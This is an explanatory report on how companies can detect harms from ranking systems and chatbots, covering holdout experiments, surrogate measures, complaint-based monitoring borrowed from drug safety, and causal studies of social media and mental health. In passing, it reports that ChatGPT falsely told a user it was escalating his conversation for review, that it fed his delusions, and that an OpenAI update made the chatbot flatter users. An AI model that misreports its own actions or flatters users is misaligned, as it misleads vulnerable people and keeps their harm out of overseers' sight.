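*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with experts from industry and universities. It reports that platforms' changes to ranking often alter how many users say they had a specific experience, such as seeing nudity or being bullied, but typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

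Even an effect that small can matter at scale. Suppose well-being follows a bell curve and the lowest 3% of users count as seriously unhappy. If everyone's well-being drops by 0.05 standard deviations, about 3.4% fall below the same threshold. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 350,000 more seriously unhappy people.

Short A/B tests work best for finding side effects that begin within days and that the team has chosen to record. An update can still have harmful side effects despite favourable test results, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew one that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

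### Holdout groups

Suppose a harm occurs in 3% of answers, and a company makes 100 changes in a year that each raise that rate by 0.01 percentage points. An A/B test would need about 46 million answers per group to detect one of these changes. Detecting their combined effect, a rise from 3% to 4%, would take only 5,300 answers per group, provided that the company has kept some users on the old version all year as a holdout group. Holdout groups can therefore reveal small harms that add up, as well as a single harm that develops slowly, but they don't show which change was responsible.

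Facebook has kept a long-running comparison group since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company assigns 0.5% of users to see almost no advertisements from the day they open an account. With 2.9 billion users in 2022, that would be about 14.5 million people. The researchers, several of whom worked for Meta, offered a sample of users money to leave Facebook for a month. The median user wanted $31.04 in the group with advertisements and $31.95 in the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook on average. Someone who measured only time could have concluded that advertisements made Facebook less valuable to users, which the responses to the offers did not show.

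The study collected 53,166 complete answers, enough to reliably detect a difference of $3.18 a month in the median. That is precise, but studying rare harms takes more answers. If the researchers had asked the same people about a harm that affects 3% of users, they could at best have reliably detected a rise to about 3.5%.

Companies have also used holdout groups to look for harm. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to assess its switch to "meaningful social interactions", comparing users who had the new ranking with a group kept on the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, it could have detected an average change of about 0.018 standard deviations. On the same bell curve as before, a shift of that size would raise the share of seriously unhappy users from 3.0% to 3.1%.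 The survey is good evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out 100,000 more unhappy people among 100 million, or greater harm to a small group.

Comparison groups can give clearer answers to narrower questions. In 2020 Instagram compared users who had received recent changes with a holdout group who hadn't. It found that the changes had made the bullying that users reported less severe, though no less common. Instagram would have missed this improvement if it had counted only how many people were bullied.

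### Two experiments in which the result changed with time

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer did not answer this. The immediate effect of showing more ads changed with the seasons and with other updates, and these fluctuations were often larger than the gradual change in users' habits.

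The team showed one group the new version and another the old version for about three months, then gave both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked on advertisements had to come from what they had seen before. To measure the change before the three months ended, the team also gave the new version to a fresh set of users each day, for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same version that day, but only the long-term group was used to it, so comparing the two showed how much habits had changed so far.

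People who had seen poor advertisements learned to be less likely to click on any advertisement, and people who had seen good ones became more likely to. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, clicking habits shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. This learning can reverse an early result. In an invented example, showing 10% more advertisements raises clicks by 6% in the first week, but users gradually become 9% less likely to click, so total clicks end up 3.5% below where they started.

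Short tests had suggested that showing more advertisements would make more money, but the longer experiments contradicted this. Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

In an experiment that lasted more than a year, Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. They don't report the size of the change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar result at YouTube. After YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Managers who relied on the early results would probably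 have rejected both changes.

These experiments show that treating users better can be good for business, but none measured harm. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that pursuing long-term retention can worsen addiction.

But Google's method would work well for detecting compulsive use. A video app could turn on autoplay for one of two groups for three months and then turn it off. If that group kept watching more than the other, autoplay had probably built a habit.

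### What spoils a comparison

Some effects shrink as the novelty wears off. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but later by only 2.5%. Other effects grow. Sigerson and colleagues' experts say that changes to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily use. If the remaining effect halves each month, a one-week test would show about 15% of the eventual effect, a two-week test 28%, and a three-month test 88%. Goli and colleagues complain that many companies call an experiment "long-run" once its result is statistically significant, even if users' behaviour has not yet settled.

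Friends in different groups also affect one another. If an app stops prompting half its users to message people late at night, their friends in the other half receive fewer messages and may sleep better too. This shrinks the difference between the groups, so the test underestimates the benefit. A company can instead assign whole schools or towns to one version, but this requires many more people, because pupils at the same school tend to give similar answers. With 500 pupils per school and a correlation of only 0.01 between their answers, the team needs about six times as many pupils as it would if it assigned them individually. Detecting a rise from 3.0% to 3.1% would then take about 5,600 schools in each group, which is impractical. Detecting a rise to 4% would take only about 64.

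The recommender itself may connect the groups, because companies often train one model on everyone's data. What the model learns from users with the new version then also changes the recommendations for users with the old one, while the new version learns mostly from people who do not have it. If 1% of users get the new version, they provide only about 1% of the training data, and the feedback loop that would follow a full launch barely begins. Training a separate model for each group avoids this mixing, but a model trained on 1% of the data may behave differently from the one the company later releases. A staged release has the same weakness, so finding no harm from the loop at 1% of users does not show that it will be harmless after a full launch.

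Short tests also tend to include too many heavy users, because people who open an app once a month may never appear during a one-week experiment. In holdout experiments that last for years, the version being tested often keeps changing, so the final difference between the groups reflects many versions rather than one.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Most companies don't want to wait a year before every launch, so they use surrogate measures, which are early results that predict later ones. The simplest surrogate is an early value of the same measure, such as lost sleep after two weeks when the concern is lost sleep after six months. Sigerson and colleagues' experts found this approach hard to beat for business outcomes. A more elaborate surrogate combines several early measures, weighted using past data.

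Suppose that in past experiments, each 1% fall in late-night sessions during the first week came with a fall of 0.05 percentage points in the share of users losing sleep six months later. A new feature cuts late-night sessions by 4%, so the team predicts a fall of 0.2 points. But if the feature works by closing the app at midnight and users switch to another app, the prediction is wrong.

It fails because surrogates rest on the assumption that a change affects the late outcome only through the early measures. In symbols, the assumption is:

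P(late outcome | early measures, version) = P(late outcome | early measures)

If two users have the same early results, knowing which version each one has should not help us predict how they will fare later. A permanent change to a feed is likely to violate this condition because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. The link between early and late results must also be the same for the new change as for the old ones. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between activity at seven days and at 60 days, then sends a notification every seventh day. The early measure rises, but it no longer predicts the later one.

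In medicine, a treatment can improve a plausible surrogate measure and still harm patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In 1989 the organisers of a large American trial stopped giving patients two of these drugs because more people were dying on them than on a placebo.

Surrogates learned from ordinary usage records can also mistake correlation for causation. People with a lot of free time may be active both this week and next year, even if raising this week's activity would have no later effect. In Pandora's advertising experiment, methods based on such records sometimes got even the direction of the long-run effect wrong. Past experiments are a safer basis, but a company needs many long ones, and most have few. Long experiments that measure harm are probably even scarcer, so a team that wants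 to predict lost sleep will first have to run some in which it asks users about their sleep.

### Withholding a safer version

A holdout group is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is safer, and intuition is a poor guide to which one is. When researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, according to Cunningham and colleagues, even though many critics of engagement ranking prefer that kind of feed.

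A holdout group is harder to justify when the team expects the new version to be safer. Suppose the team believes a redesign will cut the share of users harmed from 3.1% to 3.0%, and it keeps 0.5% of 100 million users on the old version. If the team is right, about 500 people in the holdout group will be harmed who would otherwise have been spared. If the redesign instead raises harm by the same amount, the holdout group may be the only way to discover that almost 100,000 more people are being harmed. That information is very valuable, but getting it may harm 500 people who probably never agreed to the risk.

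Facebook went further in its two-year test of a feed with fewer quality protections. It withheld protections it already used for everyone else, rather than delaying an untested improvement. Activity eventually fell, which gave managers a business reason to keep the protections. That may justify showing some adults more clickbait, but it would not justify turning off a filter for self-harm videos, where the company already has good reason to expect serious injury.

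In drug trials, an independent committee sees the results as they arrive and can end the trial once one treatment is clearly better. A company could give a similar committee access to its holdout results and commit in advance to moving everyone to the safer version when the evidence passes a stated threshold. It could also tell users that it runs such experiments and let them opt out, although people who opt out may differ from those who stay.

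A company that excluded teenagers from its experiments would know least about the users it most needs to protect. If it expects a safety feature to help, it could instead give the feature to all teenagers over three months, in random order. It could then measure the feature's effect during those months by comparing teenagers who received it early with those still waiting, and nobody would wait more than three months.

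## Monitoring for harm after release

Post-release monitoring is the organised search for harm after a product is in general use. It can find harms that surveys, A/B tests and holdout groups miss because nobody decided to measure them. Drug regulators have long done this. Since the 1960s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has kept a database of suspected side effects. Doctors, patients, relatives, lawyers and drug companies can all send it reports.

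### Why medicines need monitoring after approval

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs*. By the rule of three, if no one in a trial of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as 3 in every 1,000 patients. Regulators accept this because longer trials would keep useful drugs from sick people, and they expect to learn of some harms later.

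*Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarises a study by Downing and colleagues (2017) of all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had prompted at least one safety action, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Of the 123 actions, three were withdrawals and the rest were warnings to doctors and patients. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (69%), though it also counts lesser warnings. Both studies count only harms that regulators noticed and acted on, so the share of drugs with unexpected harms may be higher.

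One of these late discoveries was that aripiprazole, a treatment for schizophrenia and other mental illnesses, can cause compulsive behaviour. In a safety warning, the FDA (2016) linked the drug to uncontrollable urges to gamble, eat, shop and have sex. It had found 184 cases in the 13 years since approval, and 164 of them involved gambling. The details of the cases were more persuasive than their number. None of the 167 patients in the FDA's own database had a history of these problems, and their urges stopped within days to weeks of reducing the dose or quitting. In four other cases, from medical journals, the behaviour came back when the patient restarted the drug.

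### Collecting and coding reports

Companies and governments could collect reports about AI systems in much the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that both developers and users report harms, partly because companies know far more about their products than governments do. Dai, Raji and colleagues add in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that somebody must analyse the reports together and act on the findings. They know of no mainstream AI system with a scheme that does all of this.

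A company should take reports from parents, clinicians, schools and its own staff as well as from users, because someone who uses a product compulsively may be the last to notice. It should ask for the user's age, the feature involved, the dates, what happened and whether the problem eased when the person used the product less. People should also be able to describe harms that build up over weeks, which they can't do with a button beside a single post or reply.

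A user's report of harm must also reach a person. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes Allan Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT had fed his delusions for nearly a month. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report this to OpenAI, it falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review.

People who receive reports need to know when the product changes. In 2011 a company changed the formula of a thyroid drug sold in Israel, and patients began to report hormonal problems. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, health workers did not connect these problems with the drug because they had not heard about the change. Similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had already led to hundreds of reports, but the Israeli health ministry had not received that information. Developers change apps far more often than drug companies change pills, usually without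 announcing it. A dated public list of changes would let a school nurse or a parent notice that a problem began the week after an update.

Staff then assign each report to one or more standard categories, so that "can't sleep", "up till 3" and "exhausted at school" count together. A harm that has no category can go uncounted. Gendreau and Potenza (2014), in *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, searched the FDA's database for reports of compulsive behaviour among people taking a group of drugs for Parkinson's disease. Other researchers had linked the drugs to compulsive shopping, but Gendreau and Potenza found no category for it and no reports of it in either of the two years they studied. An "other" category helps only if somebody regularly rereads the reports in it and creates new categories.

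### Finding unusual clusters

Once staff have categorized the reports, they can look for a harm that comes up unusually often with one feature.

| | Mention lost sleep | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about one feature | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Complaints about all other features | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of complaints that mention the harm in each row:

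ratio = (40 / 2,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

If complaints about this feature mentioned lost sleep as rarely as other complaints do, about 10 would mention it instead of 40. Gendreau and Potenza use a common set of thresholds for drugs: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the feature and the harm were unrelated. Here it is about 62, so the cluster easily passes. A smaller feature with 3 mentions in 150 complaints would also have a ratio of 4, but its chi-squared would be 3.97, just below the threshold.

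*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* also requires the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. In the main example, the interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.8.

Passing these thresholds justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the feature harms anyone's sleep. The feature might be a late-night live stream that attracts people who already sleep badly. Chance also produces clusters when a team makes many comparisons. If a team checks 50 features against 40 categories, about 45 of the 2,000 comparisons could pass the chi-squared threshold in the direction of more complaints by chance alone, although the other two rules would remove many of these.

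The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If a bug added 2,000 complaints about crashes to the feature's total, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2 even though as many people had lost sleep. If every feature reduced users' sleep by the same amount, the ratio would be 1, so to find a harm that the whole app causes, the team has to compare complaints about the app with those from earlier years or about other apps.

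A better comparison group can remove some false clusters. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tests ratios that compare a drug only with others for similar illnesses. A video app could likewise compare its live stream with other features that people use late at night. It should also calculate the ratio separately for teenagers. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that early reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination suggested a problem among patients in general, but later analysis showed that the extra risk was in younger men.

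In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software sorted the posts into categories, and statistical tests checked every day whether any chosen category had grown by more than 5% over its past level. The tests allow for the extra false alarms that repeated checking produces, and keep the chance of ever raising one to at most 10%. The method would have flagged growth in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update.

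This result is impressive, but the researchers chose the therapy category after its importance had become clear. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, so a team in 2024 might not have known which alert mattered. A rise in posts about therapy isn't evidence of harm, since a fifth of those posts described a benefit. The categories also had to be up to date. The tests never raised an alert about therapy when they used the categories the software had built from the first 16 weeks of posts.

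### Investigating and deciding

Before the first cluster appears, the company should name the person who will investigate each one. The investigator reads every report in full, contacts some of the people who sent them, and looks for other explanations. As with aripiprazole, the most useful questions are whether the problem began after the person started using the feature, whether it eased when they stopped, and whether it came back.

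Complaints need to be analysed together as well as answered one by one. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. Vaccine regulators look for patterns across reports from the start, and have found several side effects that way.

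The team should also decide in advance what will follow from each result, as it did with its stopping rules for a staged release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that severity should count for more than the number of reports, so that one very serious case can trigger action when many mild ones would not. A video app might adopt rules like these:

| Result | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
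| One credible report of a death or serious injury | The investigator examines the case and alerts a manager who can switch off the feature | 1 day |
| At least 3 reports, ratio of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4 | The investigator reads all the reports and checks logs and surveys | 2 weeks |
| The problem eases when people stop, and no other explanation fits | The company switches off the feature for the affected group, or runs an experiment | 1 month |
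| The investigator finds another explanation | The investigator records it and checks again | 3 months |

The third rule is to act on evidence that falls short of proof. If the feature is easy to restore, an unnecessary pause does little harm compared with months of lost sleep.

### What each source misses

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after release into how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Information on use is plentiful, at least inside companies. Information on harm comes from several sources with different gaps.

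| Source | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint channels | Unexpected problems in people's own words | Most cases, and harms that people do not connect with the product |
| Incident databases | Serious events across many companies | Slow or private harms that never make the news |
| Repeated user panels | Changes over time in a known group | Rare harms, and harms that no question covers |
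| Data donated by users | Independent evidence of what people saw | People who do not volunteer |
| Automated analysis of logs | Patterns across all users | Anything that happens away from the screen |

**Incident databases** collect events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. By September 2026, the public AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697, in which a police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news reports. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates entries in the public database on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels of severity. It acknowledges that rating single incidents leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events. An example would be a million teenagers each losing half an hour of sleep.

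New government reporting schemes may have the same gap. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a White House plan for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers freely available models and AI agents. Both proposals respond mainly to models that act without permission or breach security, but a recommender system can make people lose sleep while working as designed.

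**Repeated user panels** fill part of this gap by asking the same people the same questions every few months. An open question, such as whether anything about the app has worried them lately, can reveal harms that nobody had thought to list. The company has to keep surveying people who quit the app, or the results will seem to improve as the worst-affected users leave. Even a panel of 20,000 would contain only about two cases of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

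**Donated data** lets outsiders check a product without the company's help. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and people who did not speak English fared worst. Volunteers who install the extension may be unusually critical of YouTube, and the company never revealed whether it changed anything in response. Outside projects also tend to close when their funding ends.

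**Automated analysis of logs** covers far more people. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio that groups similar conversations and uses Claude to describe each group, so staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. The privacy rules that hide very small groups also hide rare harms. Counting conversations can also understate how much a use matters to people. OpenAI has reported that companionship and social or emotional matters make up less than 2% of ChatGPT messages. But when the company replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai, Garcia and colleagues found that at least 30% of complaints about the change on the Reddit forum involved emotional attachment or support.

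A company can cover more of these gaps by combining sources. If complaints suggest that a feature disturbs sleep, the company can ask its panel about sleep and check the logs for late-night use.

### How monitoring fails

People often don't connect a slow harm with the product that caused it. If a teenager sleeps badly for two years, she and her parents may blame school or her age. Gendreau and Potenza suggest that many patients do not expect a drug to change their behaviour, so they never report such changes. They cite an estimate that people report as few as 10% of drug side effects. According to Arturo Béjar's figures, people reported about 1% of their bad experiences on Instagram, although many of those experiences were sudden and obvious.

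Publicity can increase reports of a side effect even when the risk has not changed. In 2005 and 2006, studies linking some Parkinson's drugs to compulsive sexual behaviour and other problems received wide coverage. FDA reports that mentioned both the drugs and this behaviour rose from 4 in 2004 to 30 in 2007, and the reporting ratio rose from 10 to 50, though the drugs had probably not become five times as dangerous. Discarding every report that arrives after a news story would still be a mistake, because some of the new reports may have been correct and would not otherwise have been sent. Investigators can mark the date of the story and give more weight to problems that began and were recorded before it.

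Reports also don't show how many people used the product. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* points out that the FDA's database therefore can't provide estimates of risk. In the video app example, suppose 8 million people use the suspect feature and 10 million use the others. The suspect feature then has 5 sleep complaints per million users and the others have 10, even though its reporting ratio is 4. The ratio is high only because the feature's users complain less about everything else. The company can check this within minutes by looking up the number of users, but outsiders usually can't.

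Warnings of harm are of little use if the people who receive them cannot change the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from users who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were searching chats for fraud and other abuses, but not yet for signs of distress. In April the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned about a flattering update before its release. Managers released it anyway and withdrew it only after users complained in public. The article also reports that safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the company did not pursue the idea for months.

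Monitoring teams may also have power over users but not over the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews chats in which users plan to hurt others and can ban their accounts. Banning a user may protect a victim, but it doesn't fix a fault in the chatbot. Staff can also have too much to read, as the title of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* suggests.

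### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Unlike a pill, which has the same ingredients for every patient and rarely changes, a feed differs for each user and may change several times a day. Forty complaints about "the feed" may therefore concern 40 different versions, so each report needs to include the version number, which the app can add automatically.

Patients also get many drugs from a doctor, who knows their history and can report a problem to a regulator. People use video apps without a doctor's involvement, and most complaints go to the company that profits from the app. Dai, Raji and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing who should receive reports. A company has the most information and can fix the product directly, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outside body can apply pressure, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain. Fear of lawsuits may also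 discourage companies from collecting reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the approach used in aviation, which keeps reporting separate from legal liability and gives investigations to an independent body. That might produce more honest reports, though families who had to sue to find out what companies knew would find it hard to accept.

Stopping a drug is a more informative test of whether it caused a harm than quitting an app is. When a patient stops taking aripiprazole, little else needs to change. A teenager who leaves Instagram may also lose touch with friends, so her mood could get worse even if the app was harming her sleep. Drug monitoring also cannot be a guide to harms to people who never used the product, because they have nothing to stop.

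Having the medical model also doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

In other ways software is easier to monitor than medicine. The company behind a video app can see who watched last night, for how long and until what time, while a drug company does not know who took its pill. The app company can survey those viewers the next morning, and it can switch off a feature within hours. The FDA took 13 years to collect its 184 cases of compulsive behaviour, whereas a company with a large app could ask 100,000 users of a new feature about their sleep in the first month after release.

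## Finding out whether the system causes the harm

Complaints, surveys and logs can show that heavy users of a product are unhappier than other people, but not that the product made them unhappy. People may scroll more because they feel low, or a third factor such as loneliness may both lower their mood and increase their use.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers are lonely. Lonely teenagers have a 30% chance of depression and the others a 5% chance, however much they use an app. But 60% of the lonely teenagers use the app heavily, compared with 20% of the others.

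| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total | Depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 440 | 15.7% |
| Light users | 800 | 6,400 | 7,200 | 560 | 7.8% |

Heavy users of an app could be twice as likely to be depressed even if the app has no effect on anyone, because loneliness could lead to both depression and heavy use. In that case, researchers who asked about loneliness would find the same rate of depression among lonely heavy users and lonely light users. But they can only correct for what they have measured, and no survey covers everything that might make a teenager both unhappy and likely to use a phone heavily.

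### Correlational studies

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published one of the largest studies of this kind, using surveys of 355,358 American and British adolescents. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. If use and well-being both followed bell curves, a teenager in the top tenth for use would have about a 12% chance of being in the bottom tenth for well-being, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. The 0.4% figure combines boys with girls, and social media with television and games. Other researchers who analyzed these separately found stronger links between social media and poor mental health among girls.

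A recent Australian study, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 365 adolescents with an average age of 12.8. Those who had ever used social media scored about 2 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale than those who had not, and use explained 3.4% of the variation in scores. Because the adolescents were surveyed only once, the study cannot show whether the anxiety or the social media use came first. Age may also explain part of the link, since older children are more likely to have tried social media and anxiety tends to rise with age.

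Following the same children for years helps establish the order of events. *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media* (Cunningham, 2026) reports on a decade-long study of almost 1,200 Melbourne children. Among girls aged 12 to 13 who used social media for at least two hours a day, there were about 11 additional cases of high depressive symptoms for every 100 girls. That would be a serious effect if social media caused all of it, but the order of events does not rule out a common cause. For example, a girl whose parents are separating may start using her phone more one year and become depressed the next.

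An experiment on the 2020 US election gave researchers a rare chance to check these methods. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to measure the effect of leaving the platforms. They then estimated the same effect from the same data with the two usual correlational methods, comparing heavy with light users and following individuals over time. Both methods gave errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign, so readers can't correct for bias by simply halving a correlation. Combining studies that share the same bias doesn't help either, even if there are as many as the 226 in one review the paper cites.

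### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. Students could not choose when it reached their college, so its staggered arrival was close to an experiment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matches the arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 consecutive rounds of a national survey of student health.

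The method compares changes in depression rather than levels. Suppose depression rises from 25% to 28% at a college that has just received Facebook, and from 24% to 25% at a college still waiting for it. Depression at the first college would probably have risen by 1 percentage point without Facebook too, so the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. Permanent differences between the colleges cancel out, as do national events that affect both equally.

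Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 in every 100. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job. Students whose age, sex and similar characteristics made them more prone to mental illness suffered most, and more of them received a diagnosis, had therapy or took antidepressants. The harm grew over at least the first two and a half years on the platform, which is evidence against the idea that people quickly learn to cope.

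The results suggest that Facebook made students more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use explained the harm, so the study offers little support for blaming compulsive use.

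The method fails if mental health at the colleges that received Facebook early was already worsening relative to the rest. This is a reasonable worry, because Harvard and a community college differ in many ways. The researchers allowed for steady differences in trend between colleges. They also compared students at the same college who took the same survey but had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time, a comparison that does not depend on colleges having the same trend. The evidence is still limited because students reported their own symptoms and Facebook in 2005 was very different from Facebook now.

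### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen participants to stop using a service, then measure how they differ from the rest. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody has measured, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to stopping.

In an early large experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that, among 1,637 participants, leaving improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, and that people who started out in a worse mood benefited more.

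The experiment before the 2020 election was far larger. Meta switched off participants' accounts. A random 27% of participants received $150 to stay away for six weeks, while the others received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups knew they were in a study about leaving social media, so people were less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it. The final survey asked how often in the past four weeks participants had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

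| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Fall in daily use of that app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | Close to zero |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a user who began at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Group that seemed to gain most | People aged 35 and over | Women aged 18 to 24 |

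The Facebook effect on happiness is equivalent to about 5 people in every 100 moving up one step, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The effect on the whole index is a little over a fifth as large as that of the average psychological treatment. The Instagram result is less certain. It would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only outcome tested, but it does not meet the study's threshold once the researchers adjust for testing 61 outcomes.

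For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues did not specify this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result fits concerns many people already had about Instagram.

Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week produced estimates ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. The lowest and highest came from studies of about 150 people each, and chance can shift results a lot in studies that small. The average of the seven estimates, weighted by precision, is 0.11.

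The 2020 results apply most directly to adults who would leave an app for $25 a week. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and it left out anyone too attached to an app to accept the money. No one under 18 could take part. The experiment also measured the effects of five extra weeks away from an app during a tense election, although people more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more than others.

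### What a small average can hide

An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone improved slightly. The average would be the same if 3% of people improved by 2 standard deviations, a very large change, and the rest stayed the same (0.03 × 2 = 0.06).

The table shows the same calculation for a harmful effect. It uses the same bell curve as the earlier examples, in which the lowest 3% of people are seriously unhappy at the start.

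| Effect of the product | Average fall | Seriously unhappy, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| Everyone falls by 0.06 | 0.06 | 343 |
| A random 3% fall by 2 | 0.06 | 455 |

The last two rows have the same average, but the concentrated effect adds 155 seriously unhappy people per 10,000, compared with 43 in the other row. If a study reports only the average, readers can't tell which of these cases occurred.

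The 2020 experiment gives limited support to the idea that harm is concentrated. The estimate for young women on Instagram was more than twice the estimate for any other age and sex group. But people who began with a below-average emotional state did not benefit significantly more than the rest, unlike in the 2018 experiment. Splitting the sample in half is a crude test, because a harm to 3% of people would be heavily diluted in either half.

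### Project Mercury

Meta ran its own deactivation study with the survey company Nielsen. Morris's *Allegations against Meta* reports that the study, called Project Mercury, began in 2019 and was meant to cover polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. Its results became public through filings by American school districts that are suing Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

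The filings allege that Meta then ended the project and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. An employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", Firstpost reports. Meta has said publicly that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *meta accused of burying research that linked facebook usage to teen depression*.

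Meta's objection is partly valid. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do. Every deactivation experiment has this problem, since nobody can leave Facebook without noticing. But a better design can reduce it, so the objection is more a reason to improve a study than to abandon the subject. The 2020 election experiment, for example, reduced the problem by asking both groups to leave for at least a week.

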